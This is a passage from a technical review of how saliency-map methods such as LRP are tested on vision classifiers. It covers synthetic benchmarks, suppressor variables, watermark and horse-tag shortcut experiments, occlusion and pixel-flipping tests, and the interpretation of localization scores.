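*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced SMERF, a benchmark in which the experimenter chooses the rule that the network learns. Each 64 × 64 image has a black background and may contain the letter A or B, a large box and a small box, all at random positions. In the simplest task, the label is 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. In a more complex task, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter if the small box is absent.

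Kim and colleagues trained a network on every permitted combination of objects and checked that it was nearly perfect on each one. Images that differ in only one object showed whether that object changed the prediction. These masks are better supported than CLEVR-XAI's because these tests check the network's behaviour without using a heatmap.

They tested ten methods, including four variants of LRP, and called a heatmap successful if more than half of its attribution lay on the relevant objects. On the simple tasks, LRP and most other methods succeeded on average. Adding irrelevant objects lowered their scores even though the labeling rule stayed the same. On the complex tasks, LRP's average only just reached the threshold. The only method that succeeded for every combination of objects in any complex task was LRP with the ε rule, in the task where the label is 1 only if both boxes are present.

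The heatmaps typically failed by highlighting everything in the image. In the complex task above, an image with a letter and a large box but no small box should have its relevance on the letter, yet heatmaps often marked the large box as well. A user could not work out from these heatmaps which rule the network had learned. This is a serious problem because the main purpose of heatmaps is to discover unknown rules.

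The absence of an object can also be evidence. In that same image, the network must detect that the small box is missing before it can rely on the letter. The SMERF mask contains only the letter, so relevance on the empty background counts against a method even if the network used that background to detect the box's absence.

#### Removing parts of a bird

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured importance more directly. They rendered 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They then rendered the same bird without a given part and recorded the change in the logit. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't create an unfamiliar kind of image, as pasting a grey patch over a photograph does. An explanation does well if the relevance it gives each part correlates with the measured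 changes.

This method does not have to assume that the network uses the whole bird. However, it treats each part separately, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. If either the beak or the tail is enough on its own to identify a species, removing one of them may hardly change the logit, so neither would appear to matter. They address this with a second score that compares the highlighted parts with sets of parts that are sufficient to identify the species.

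### Photographs with an added cue

Other experiments keep real photographs but change what predicts the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) assigned labels to photographs of birds at random, so the birds themselves did not predict the label. It then altered the photographs in one class, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting its hue. A network whose accuracy is well above 50% must be using the alteration.

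The random labels are essential because a network may not use a cue even when it correlates perfectly with the label. An earlier benchmark paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds, on the assumption that networks trained on these images would rely on the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network could reach high accuracy on those images using the animal alone, the background alone or both.

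About 70 of the 100 networks had an accuracy above 95%, so nearly all the relevance should have been in the altered region. None of the five methods tested, which did not include LRP, consistently put it there. The best, SHAP, put 69% of its attribution in the region on average when the region covered 40% of the image. A uniform map would put 40% there, so SHAP achieved only about half of the possible improvement.

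The methods detected some kinds of alteration much less well than others. They usually detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can use either to classify an image. The mask included the place where a missing watermark would have been, so relevance there counted as correct. For most methods and alterations, the share of relevance in the region did not clearly increase as a network became more accurate during training, even though the network must have been relying on the alteration more. Zhou and colleagues recommend first testing any attribution method on a network that is certain to use a known cue.

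### Pixels that cancel noise

All these masks leave out pixels that say nothing about the label. But a good classifier may need such pixels. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two inputs:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

Here s is the signal that determines the label and d is a disturbance unrelated to it. The second input, x₂, contains only the disturbance, so a classifier using x₂ alone could do no better than chance. Yet subtracting x₂ from the first input recovers the signal exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. An input that improves a prediction without being informative on its own is called a suppressor variable.

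In a photograph, x₁ could be a pixel on a dog's coat and x₂ a pixel on the wall behind it. The lighting, d, brightens both. Suppose two breeds differ only in their coats, with s = 1 for the pale breed and s = −1 for the dark one. The pale breed's logit is x₁ − x₂ and the dark breed's is x₂ − x₁. The table shows one dog of each breed, with d = 3 and the coat pixel as the object.

| Dog | x₁ (coat) | x₂ (wall) | Logit | Basic rule: coat, wall | αβ rule (α = 1, β = 0): coat, wall | μ |
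|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4, −3 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Dark | 2 | 3 | 1 | −2, 3 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The classifier does the same calculation for both dogs and is right both times, but μ is 1 for the pale dog and 0 for the dark one. For the dark dog, both rules put all the positive relevance on the wall.

The cancellation need not be exact. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) considers two inputs whose disturbances are correlated but not identical. If the correlation is c and the disturbances have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the best linear classifier gives the second input −cσ₁/σ₂ times the weight of the first. The second input is uninformative, but its weight can be larger in magnitude than the first's if its disturbance is weaker.

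#### Error or faithful report

In a paper revised in April 2026, Haufe and colleagues regard relevance on a suppressor as a failure. They argue that an attribution method is useful for finding faults in a classifier only if the features it marks are statistically associated with the label. Otherwise a radiologist might reject a sound classifier because its heatmap highlights healthy tissue, even though the classifier uses that tissue only to correct for noise elsewhere. They list LRP among the methods that do not meet this condition. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that attribution methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders, which are associated with the label through a common cause or a spurious link. A heatmap might therefore highlight the wall because the classifier uses it to correct for lighting, or because one breed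 was usually photographed against a particular wall.

The opposing view is that relevance describes the classifier, not the world. Repainting the wall pixel alone changes the logit, so the classifier's output does depend on that pixel, and a heatmap that left it out would misrepresent the calculation. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as statistical relation to the target, and argues for requiring the second.

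The two sides consider different changes to the image. Repainting the wall pixel changes only x₂ and therefore changes the logit, while dimming the lights changes both pixels equally and leaves the logit the same. Haufe and colleagues point out that in an example like this the output is independent of the suppressor, which makes it doubtful whether the classifier "uses" it.

If evidence means the parts of the image on which the output depends, the wall is evidence, and relevance on it is faithful. It would be a mistake to conclude that the wall predicts the breed. Even under this definition, attribution localization fails as a measure of faithfulness, because a faithful heatmap can score low whenever a classifier uses the context to cancel noise. Tests that remove pixels do not settle the dispute either, since they change one part of the image and leave the rest alone, so they count the suppressor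 as important.

### Watermarks that carry no information

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used photographs to test whether relevance follows what a network has learned. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class but could act as a suppressor. In the third, it never appeared. The table shows how well each network separated the classes, measured as the chance that it ranks a random dog above a random cat.

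| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: on half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first network did much worse when the watermark no longer indicated a dog, so it had clearly learned to use the watermark. The second network did equally well on all three test sets. The first network's heatmaps should therefore highlight the watermark much more strongly than the second's.

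The heatmaps barely differed between networks that had learned to use the watermark and those that had learned to disregard it. Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute relevance in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image, which amounts to μw with absolute values. This ratio was typically about 2 for watermarked photographs in all three conditions, and about 1 without the watermark. The presence of the watermark accounted for 67% of the variation in the ratio under the ε rule and 54% under the αβ rule, while what the network had learned about it accounted for only 3% under either rule. They conclude that relevance mainly follows salience, meaning brightness and sharp edges, and report that a simple edge filter gives similar results.

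Some of this relevance may still be faithful. The third network's performance fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs, so the unfamiliar watermark affected its output. The second network may have subtracted the watermark from the parts of the animal it covered. Clark and colleagues reject this suppression as the main cause because the second network gave the watermark less relevance than the third, but the comparison is weak if the watermark influenced the third network for a different reason.

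A further experiment is harder to explain away. They reversed the encoding of brightness, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. However, adding the watermark now lowered the relevance of the area under the ε rule, while still raising it under the αβ rule. At least for the ε rule, a large part of the relevance seems to depend on which numbers represent light and dark.

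A heatmap that highlights a printed tag might look much the same if the classifier had not learned to use the tag, so the heatmap alone is not enough to support the common inference that it had.

### From synthetic images to photographs

The pixel encoding also makes some synthetic tests easier than tests on photographs. Under the basic and ε rules, a pixel with the value zero contributes nothing and receives no relevance. If black is encoded as zero, these rules cannot put relevance on SMERF's black background, whatever the network computes. CLEVR-XAI's grey floor lacks this advantage, and applying the ε rule throughout the network did very poorly there. Arras and colleagues similarly expect that gradient times input would have scored better if they had shifted the pixel values to bring the floor close to zero.

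Rankings of LRP rules therefore do not carry over well between datasets. On CLEVR-XAI, the best setting used the box rule in the first layer and the αβ rule in all the others, and switching to the ε rule near the output did not improve results. But on the VOC photographs that Kohlbrenner and colleagues used, composites clearly beat the αβ rule applied throughout. A practitioner who chose a rule from one synthetic benchmark could easily choose the wrong one for photographs.

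The effect of realistic backgrounds is less clear. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case score was far below the threshold, even on the simple tasks. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts for their birds and found that the results hardly changed, because the networks learned to ignore these distractions. The tests use different tasks and scores, so it is uncertain why the results differ.

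Failures on synthetic data generalize to real photographs better than successes do. If a method cannot tell a relevant box from an irrelevant one on a black background, there is little reason to trust it on a crowded photograph, and Kim and colleagues describe their results as a rough upper limit on performance in realistic settings. The mosaics are the most relevant success for LRP because they use deep networks trained on real photographs and exclude the object prior. In these tests, a suitable composite can find the right quarter of an image, but μ on a single photograph depends on much finer distinctions between the object and its surroundings.

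## Altering images to find what a real classifier relies on

Researchers can test a classifier trained on ordinary photographs by covering or replacing part of an image and measuring how the output changes. These tests do not assume that a heatmap is correct, but their results depend on what replaces that part and on what remains in the image.

### Covering the object or the context

Kohlbrenner and colleagues assumed that their classifiers relied mainly on the object. To test this, they made two altered copies of each photograph, one with everything inside the object's box covered and the other with everything outside it covered. They replaced each covered pixel with the dataset's mean colour at that position. They then measured the change in the true class's logit and averaged it over boxes of similar size.

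On both VOC and ImageNet, covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the context did. The difference was clearest for small objects, which are also the most convincing cases. If a box fills a tenth of the image, covering the context replaces nine times as many pixels as covering the object, yet it lowered the logit less on average.

The test supports the claim that the object matters more than the context in a typical photograph. It does not give the share of relevance that belongs on the object, because the two drops need not add up to the logit. Suppose a classifier receives one signal from the object and one from the context, and both equal 10. If it outputs the larger signal, covering either the object or the context leaves the logit at 10, so both drops are 0. If it outputs the smaller signal, covering either one reduces the logit to 0, so both drops are 10. Neither pair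 of drops determines how to divide the logit of 10 between the object and the context.

This gap matters because Kohlbrenner and colleagues ranked methods by μ. The occlusion result is compatible with a correct μ of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, so it can't show that a higher score is more accurate. An average over all classes can also hide a class for which the classifier relies on something outside the box.

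### Removing an input from the small network

In the two-input network, occlusion and relevance can give different results even though every step is known. The network's output for each combination of inputs, with a missing input set to zero, is as follows.

| Inputs present | Output f |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| x₂ = 2 | 4 |
| both | 3 |

Removing x₂ lowers the output from 3 to 2. Removing x₁ raises it to 4, even though none of the propagation rules gave x₁ negative relevance.

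The disagreement comes from the ReLU at h₁. Under the basic rule, x₁ receives 2 through h₁ and −2 through h₂. Removing x₁ lowers the sum at h₁ from 1 to −1, but the ReLU turns −1 into 0, so h₁ falls by only 1. Removing x₁ also raises h₂ from 1 to 2, which adds 2 to the output because h₂ counts double, so the net change in the output is +1.

As x₁ is gradually lowered from 1 to 0.5, the loss at h₁ exactly offsets the gain at h₂, so the output stays at 3, as a relevance of zero would suggest. At 0.5, h₁ switches off, and the output then rises to 4 as x₁ falls further. The basic rule describes the network near the actual input, whereas occlusion compares two inputs that are far apart.

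Whether x₁ helps the class also depends on what else is present. On its own, x₁ raises the output from 0 to 2, but added to x₂ it lowers the output from 4 to 3. Shapley values average these two effects, giving x₁ a value of 0.5 and x₂ a value of 2.5. For this input, the γ rule with γ = 0.5 happens to give the same numbers. So removing an input has no single effect even in this example, and a photograph has thousands of pixels that can interact in this way.

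### The horse photographs

Occlusion is more decisive when a heatmap has already highlighted something specific to remove. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* compared the CaffeNet that Kohlbrenner and colleagues later used with an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, on the VOC 2007 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier measures small patches all over the image, compares them with 256 typical patterns learned from the training photographs, and summarises the differences in a long list of numbers. A linear classifier then weights these numbers for each class. The Fisher vector classifier also summarises the image's thirds and quarters separately, so it can learn that a pattern matters in one part of the frame.

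The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher classifier and 81.6% for the network. Average precision measures how consistently a classifier ranks photographs of a class above all others. In the LRP heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher classifier's lay mostly on a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, and they came from the same horse-themed website. Nobody had reported this, although VOC had been a standard benchmark for years.

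When the researchers erased the tag, the Fisher classifier no longer detected the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher classifier classified it as a horse. The meadow may have contributed to the error, but the classifier did not classify the picture as a horse without the tag. Across the test set, the Fisher classifier detected a considerably larger proportion of the horses in photographs with a tag than in those without one, while the network's detection rate showed little difference.

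The researchers used the heatmap to find the tag, and changing the tag established that the classifier relied on it. The heatmap alone could not establish this, because the cat and dog experiment by Clark and colleagues showed that a heatmap can highlight a watermark whether or not the classifier has learned to use it.

### How class averages hid the cues

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already measured in 2016 how much context these two classifiers use. Their outside-inside ratio is higher when more relevance per pixel falls outside the object's box. The table gives some of their class averages and the mean over all 20 classes, calculated from their figures.

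| Class | Fisher classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Mean of 20 classes | 0.43 | 0.30 |

When classifying boats, the Fisher classifier responds to the water along the bottom of the picture. The boats themselves often get negative relevance because they block the view of the water. When shown a shipwreck on land, the classifier predicted "aeroplane".

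Horses have an ordinary ratio of 0.40, slightly below the Fisher classifier's mean and lower than the ratios of seven other classes. Anyone searching this list for a classifier that relies on an accidental cue would have started with boats, aeroplanes and birds. Water is common in photographs of boats, but only a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, so the tag has less effect on the class average. If the ratio were 1 for the tagged photographs and 0.25 for the rest, the average would be 0.40. The formula also divides by the area outside the box, so it averages strong relevance on a tiny tag with all the empty context around it.

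Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network generally uses less context than the Fisher classifier. This is true on average, but the network's ratio is higher in eight of the 20 classes, including chairs and sofas. Indoor photographs often show several kinds of furniture together, so a network can learn to treat a table as evidence for a chair. Part of the difference between the classifiers may also come from LRP itself, because it spreads the Fisher classifier's relevance evenly over each patch, and some of that relevance crosses the edge of the box.

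They also compared three networks on ImageNet and found that GoogLeNet, the deepest and most accurate, used the least context. They caution that a network's layer types, as well as its depth, may affect how sparse its heatmaps are.

### Finding cues by clustering heatmaps

Inspecting heatmaps one by one avoids the averaging but is slow. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person only has to inspect the groups.

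SpRAy computes a heatmap for every photograph of a class, shrinks it to a grid of, say, 20 × 20 cells, and links it to the few heatmaps most similar to it. The links form a matrix, with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every linked pair. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, four heatmaps in two separate pairs give two blocks with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each block has the eigenvalues 0 and 2, so the matrix has two zero eigenvalues, one for each group. Real groups are rarely completely separate, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

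SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher classifier's heatmaps for horse images. In one group, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another it lay on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it lay on the tag, which sits in a different place in upright photographs than in wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves, or the network's heatmaps, did not separate the images this way.

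The evidence is weaker for the hurdles than for the tag. Both classifiers found more of the horses in photographs with hurdles. The researchers argue from the network's heatmaps that it was responding to horses photographed head-on in mid-jump, rather than to the hurdles themselves. Erasing the hurdles would have been a more direct test.

SpRAy also uncovered a cue in the neural network for aeroplanes, the class where one seemed least likely because the network's ratio, 0.09, was the lowest of all 20 classes. In one group of aeroplane heatmaps, much of the relevance lay along the top and bottom borders. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the edge of each photograph, which usually produced plain blue bands for aeroplanes. Inspecting the heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye had not revealed the problem.

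To check this, they made the photographs square in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score. Random noise in the strips lowered it most and removed the relevance there, while the relevance on the photograph itself hardly changed. Sky blue lowered the average least, and slightly raised the score in two example images. The network therefore uses the strips, though it does not depend mainly on them. A low ratio or a high μ does not guarantee that a classifier uses no accidental cue.

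### Removing regions in order of relevance

Editing a tag tests only whether the classifier relies on that tag. To test heatmaps more generally, researchers remove parts of an image in the order the heatmap ranks them, starting with the most relevant. If the heatmap is faithful, the first removals should lower the classifier's score the most. Bach and colleagues had done this with single pixels in black-and-white images, a test known as pixel flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to regions of colour photographs.

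They divided each image into blocks of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the most relevant block with random values, then the next, up to 100 blocks or 15.7% of the image. The result is the average drop in the class score f over all steps, including step 0:

(1 / (L + 1)) · Σₖ (f(original) − f(after k removals)), for k = 0 to L

If removing three blocks in turn lowers the score from 10 to 6, 4 and 3, the average drop, including the initial zero, is (0 + 4 + 6 + 7)/4 = 4.25. If removing the same blocks in a worse order lowers the score to 9, 7 and 3, the average drop is 2.75. Samek and colleagues repeated the random filling ten times for each of 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They explained the predicted class for each image.

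LRP did best on all three, ahead of deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and maps of gradient size. On one dataset, the gradient maps did worse than a random order. The ε rule did slightly better than the αβ rule with α = 2. The ImageNet classifier was CaffeNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that the basic rule also localizes better than the αβ rule on the VOC version of that network, so the same kind of rule did better at both localization and region removal in this shallow network. In the deeper networks of *Playing the Network Backward*, the settings chosen for localization were not the best at pixel flipping.

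Samek and colleagues chose this test over comparing heatmaps with the objects in the images. They warn that "a heatmap is not a segmentation mask" and that context or missing features may decide the class.

Deletion and insertion, which Otsuki and colleagues combined when they tested LRP on ResNet, closely resemble pixel flipping. In the two-input network, the output goes from 3 to 2 to 0 if x₂ is deleted first, and from 3 to 4 to 0 if x₁ is deleted first. Averaged over all three values, the drop from 3 is 1.33 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, so heatmaps that rank x₂ first score better.

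The basic, ε, αβ and γ rules all rank x₂ first, so they get the same result on this removal test. But if x₁ is the object, their values of μ range from 0 to 0.33, because μ depends on how much relevance each pixel gets. Removal tests of this kind use only the order of the pixels, so a heatmap can get a perfect score and still put too much or too little of its relevance on the object.

### What fills the gap

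The most common objection to these tests is that the altered images look unlike anything in the training data. A photograph with a patch of random colours may get a low score because the patch covered evidence or because the random colours themselves disrupted the classifier. Samek and colleagues partly allow for this by reporting results relative to removing patches in a random order, which adds the same amount of noise. But the noise itself may disrupt the classifier more in some places than in others, such as across an object's outline.

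The choice of fill can also change the answer, as the two-input network shows.

| Change | Output (originally 3) |
|---|---|
| x₁ replaced by 0 | 4 |
| x₁ replaced by 0.5 | 3 |
| x₂ replaced by 0 | 2 |
| x₂ replaced by 1 | 1.5 |

x₁ counts against the class with one fill but has no effect with the other. Replacing x₂ with 1 lowers the class score more than removing it does. Similarly, the aeroplane strips hardly mattered when they were filled with sky blue but mattered a great deal when they were filled with random noise.

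The occlusion test of object and context has the same weakness. The mean colour over thousands of photographs is smooth and nearly uniform, and the aeroplane results came from the same CaffeNet, which had learned to associate plain borders with aeroplanes. Covering an aeroplane's context with it could therefore add evidence for the class while removing other evidence, making the context seem less important than it is.

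Removal tests can also favour coarse heatmaps. If a heatmap marks every third pixel of a zebra's stripes, the stripes are still easy to recognise from the remaining pixels after those are deleted, whereas deleting a solid patch of the same area completely removes the stripes inside it. This may partly explain why Otsuki and colleagues got much higher scores by rounding their finished heatmaps to eight levels. Removing fixed blocks, as Samek and colleagues do, reduces this advantage because every method then removes pieces of the same shape, but it also prevents the test from measuring any detail smaller than a block.

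Later studies have tried to make the altered images more natural. Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the training data, while Tredowicz and colleagues filled regions of real photographs with real pixels from an image of another class. The second method creates artificial seams and adds evidence for the other class.

Generative models can alter an image without leaving visible seams. A counterfactual explainer searches for a small, realistic change to the whole image that reverses the classifier's decision. The classifier probably relies on whatever changed, such as a mouth that starts to smile or a watermark that becomes bolder. The result also depends on the generator, which may have learned the same accidental associations as the classifier from the same photographs.

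### Retraining after removal

Another way to deal with unnatural images is to train a new network on images altered in the same way. The experimenter computes heatmaps for all the training and test images, replaces each image's most relevant pixels with a constant colour, and trains the new network on the altered training images. If it is much less accurate on the altered test images than the original network was on the unaltered ones, the removed pixels carried information about the class.

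But retraining tests what information the data contain, which may differ from what the original classifier used. Suppose a faithful heatmap of the Fisher classifier marks the source tag, and the experimenter erases the tag from every horse photograph. A new classifier can learn to recognise the horses or the hurdles instead, so its accuracy may hardly fall. The heatmap would then score poorly, although it correctly identified what the original classifier relied on.

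The shape of the erased area can also reveal the class. If a grey patch appears in the lower left corner of many horse photographs and few others, the new classifier can use the patch just as the old one used the tag. For both reasons, good accuracy after retraining is weak evidence against a heatmap. A large fall in accuracy is more informative, but only about how useful the removed pixels were. Altering a trained classifier's inputs without retraining is the more relevant test of what that particular classifier relies on, even though the altered images are unnatural.

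### Accidental cues that are harder to find

The source tag was an easy target, since it was either present or absent, always looked much the same and appeared on a fifth of the horse photographs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on less convenient cues. They trained small ResNets on five image collections, each with two classes and one misleading cue:

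- the brightness of the background behind a coloured square
- the opacity of a watermark, for recognising smiles
- a person's gender, for recognising blond hair
- the colour cast of tissue images from different hospitals, for recognising tumours
- the size of an ovarian follicle, for recognising its stage of growth

They used the follicle images unchanged. For each of the others, they built two training sets in which the cue usually but not always matched the class. Each set had 1,000 images, with only ten in each of the rarest combinations of class and cue. For example, a watermark might be bold on nearly all the smiling faces and on only ten of the faces that weren't smiling.

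Most of the classifiers relied heavily on the cue. In the smile set where bold watermarks nearly always appeared with smiles, accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue was 51.3%, about the same as guessing. Heatmaps of individual faces showed the watermark clearly. In explanations of the class "not smiling", a bold watermark received negative relevance, which μ would leave out.

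Clustering was much less successful than looking at single faces. Delzer and Bender computed relevance with a version of LRP that can follow selected channels, and tried different layers, settings and clustering algorithms. They consistently got accurate groups only for the coloured squares. In the smile set, the cluster that should have held the ten unsmiling faces with bold watermarks contained 30 images, six of them correct. They found no usable clusters for blond hair, where the heatmaps grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender. In one set of tissue images, the clusters depended on a black bar that happened to appear in a few pictures.

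Even in the successful cases, automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers drew the boundaries by hand on a two-dimensional plot. They knew which cue they were looking for, and someone who did not would probably have found less. Heatmaps that looked clear to a person did not reliably produce good clusters, and some that looked poor produced good ones. Part of the difficulty comes from the study's design, since ten images may be too few to form a recognisable group. The study shows that SpRAy can miss rare or gradual cues, but it does not show that SpRAy would now fail on the horse tag.

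Delzer and Bender also used the clusters to correct the classifiers. P-ClArC estimates the direction in a network's inner layer that corresponds to the cue and removes it from every image's representation. RR-ClArC continues the training with a penalty on sensitivity to that direction. Both methods require labels showing which images contain the cue, and the table compares results using true labels with results using labels from SpRAy. The last column shows counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which uses neither LRP nor such labels. CFKD generates realistic images that change the classifier's decision, and a teacher judges whether the class has really changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the image to the training data. All figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue. The table covers the five sets with usable clusters. "Two rare groups" and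 "one rare group" give the number of combinations that had only ten images.

| Images | Uncorrected | P-ClArC: true labels | P-ClArC: SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC: true labels | RR-ClArC: SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, one rare group | 68.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiles, two rare groups | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
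| Tissue, one rare group | 75.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

With SpRAy labels, P-ClArC improved every classifier in the table, though by only about one point on the tissue images. RR-ClArC's effect ranged from a gain of almost 36 points to a loss of nearly four. Some of this variation is due to chance. The researchers chose settings using a validation set that had only two images from each rare group except the follicles. This may explain why SpRAy labels sometimes gave better results than true ones.

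CFKD did best on three of the five sets, and only RR-ClArC with true labels beat it on a fourth. Its advantage is somewhat less convincing because Delzer and Bender used a teacher network trained on balanced data to judge the generated images, whereas a practitioner would need an expert, and because Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. CFKD did not help on the tissue images, and the researchers could not find out why because they lacked the medical knowledge to tell whether the generated images were realistic.

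## Deciding what a high or low score shows

A localization score depends on both the classifier and the heatmap, so an analyst who wants to measure one needs independent knowledge of the other. In 2016, Lapuschkin and colleagues assumed the heatmaps were accurate and used localization scores to assess the classifier. Kohlbrenner and colleagues later used such scores to assess LRP, assuming that the classifier relied on the object.

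### One score and two unknowns

What counts as an error depends on which of these inferences is made. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted rail tracks for "train" and tableware for "dining table". Lapuschkin and colleagues considered these heatmaps sensible and concluded that the context can be the informative part of an image. Under Kohlbrenner and colleagues' assumption, relevance on the rail tracks would count against LRP.

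Both groups tested their premise. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed image regions in order of relevance, and LRP's order did better than a random one. Kohlbrenner and colleagues relied on their occlusion test. Neither kind of test shows how much of the relevance should fall on the object.

The two studies used the same CaffeNet on the same VOC 2007 photographs. The μ that Kohlbrenner and colleagues report for this network ranges from 0.403 to 0.539, depending on the propagation rules. Because the classifier stays the same while μ changes, μ cannot be read as the share of the classifier's positive evidence that the object supplies.

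A simplified model makes the problem explicit. Let r be the share of the classifier's evidence that lies on the object, and let b be the share of relevance that the object prior alone would put there. Suppose that a fraction q of the heatmap follows the evidence and the rest follows the object prior. Then

μ = qr + (1 − q)b

A control heatmap gives an estimate of b, but q and r remain unknown. If b is 0.6, a μ of 0.7 could come from a completely faithful heatmap of a classifier that takes 70% of its evidence from the object, or from a quarter-faithful heatmap of a classifier that takes all its evidence from the object.

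Comparing two methods on one classifier does not remove the difficulty. If b is the same for both, their scores differ by

μ₁ − μ₂ = (q₁ − q₂)(r − b)

The more faithful method therefore scores higher only if r is greater than b. Suppose b is 0.6 and the two methods have q values of 0.9 and 0.3. If r is 0.8, they score 0.78 and 0.66, the right order. If r is 0.4, they score 0.42 and 0.54, and the less faithful method scores higher.

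Even when a classifier relies mainly on the object, with an r of 0.65, a method that drifts towards the middle of the image could still outscore a faithful one. This could happen on images from twenty ImageNet classes, where a centred disc had 72% of its area inside the boxes.

The 2016 inference is safer when used to compare classifiers. If q and b are the same for classifiers A and B, their scores differ by q(r_A − r_B), so the scores put r_A and r_B in the right order whenever q is above zero. The assumption that q and b are the same for both classifiers is more plausible for two similar networks than for a network and a Fisher vector classifier, because LRP handles networks and Fisher vector classifiers differently.

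The model leaves out noise unrelated to the evidence or the object prior. It also assumes that evidence can be separated cleanly into object and context, which is not true of every classifier.

### The two readings of a high score

Kohlbrenner and colleagues hold the transparency reading. In its strongest form, it combines the score with other evidence and rests on three premises:

- The classifier takes a larger share of its evidence from the object than the object prior alone would put there.
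- The heatmap depends on the trained weights and on the chosen class.
- The method does not owe its score to its resolution or to settings chosen to raise the score.

If these premises are true, relevance outside the mask is mostly error, and a method that puts less relevance there is probably more faithful. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites yield "measurably more representative attribution maps". They use their occlusion test to support a weaker version of the first premise, namely that the classifier relies mainly on the object.

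On class dependence, they point out that VGG-16 learned to distinguish several objects in one photograph, although each training image had only one label. The composites' heatmaps reflect this, but the evidence is a few example images. The third premise is the weakest, because practitioners had chosen the composite's rules by looking at heatmaps.

On the object-prior reading, a high score mainly reflects large, central, textured objects and methods that tend to highlight them. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* makes the general argument that a method which always favours the foreground scores best, and warns that relying on localization metrics alone can mislead. The survey rates twelve metrics by what they can measure. It gives the pointing game the top mark for localization and none for fidelity to the model, and gives pixel flipping the top mark for fidelity.

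The survey does not discuss the size or position of objects, but Nishankar and colleagues attribute near-perfect pointing-game scores to large, central boxes. Neither work claims that the object prior explains every high score. It cannot explain all of LRP's high scores, because LRP composites found the right photograph in the mosaics of Rao and colleagues, where a heatmap that ignores the class gains no advantage on average.

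If a classifier relies on the context, as the grass classifier does, its score should be low on the transparency reading and high on the object-prior reading.

### Four combinations of score and classifier

| Score | Classifier relies mainly on | Explanations that remain | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | object | the heatmap follows the evidence, or it follows the object prior | explain another class in the same image; alter the highlighted parts of the object |
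| High | context | the heatmap misses the evidence, or the mask contains some of the context | replace the box with an outline; train a classifier to use a planted cue outside the object |
| Low | object | the heatmap is noisy or coarse, or the mask leaves out part of the object | compute a finer heatmap; compare it with a uniform map; inspect the mask |
| Low | context | the heatmap follows the evidence, or it is noisy and scores low by coincidence | alter the highlighted context, then an equal area of context elsewhere |

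An analyst cannot know from the score alone what the classifier relies on. The analyst therefore has to test this before interpreting the score, and the test should not use the heatmap being evaluated.

#### High scores

Even when the classifier relies on the object, a high score doesn't identify which feature of the object it uses. For sheep, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on the wool, while the neural network's lay mostly along the animal's outline. Wool and outline are both inside the box, so relevance on either raises μ.

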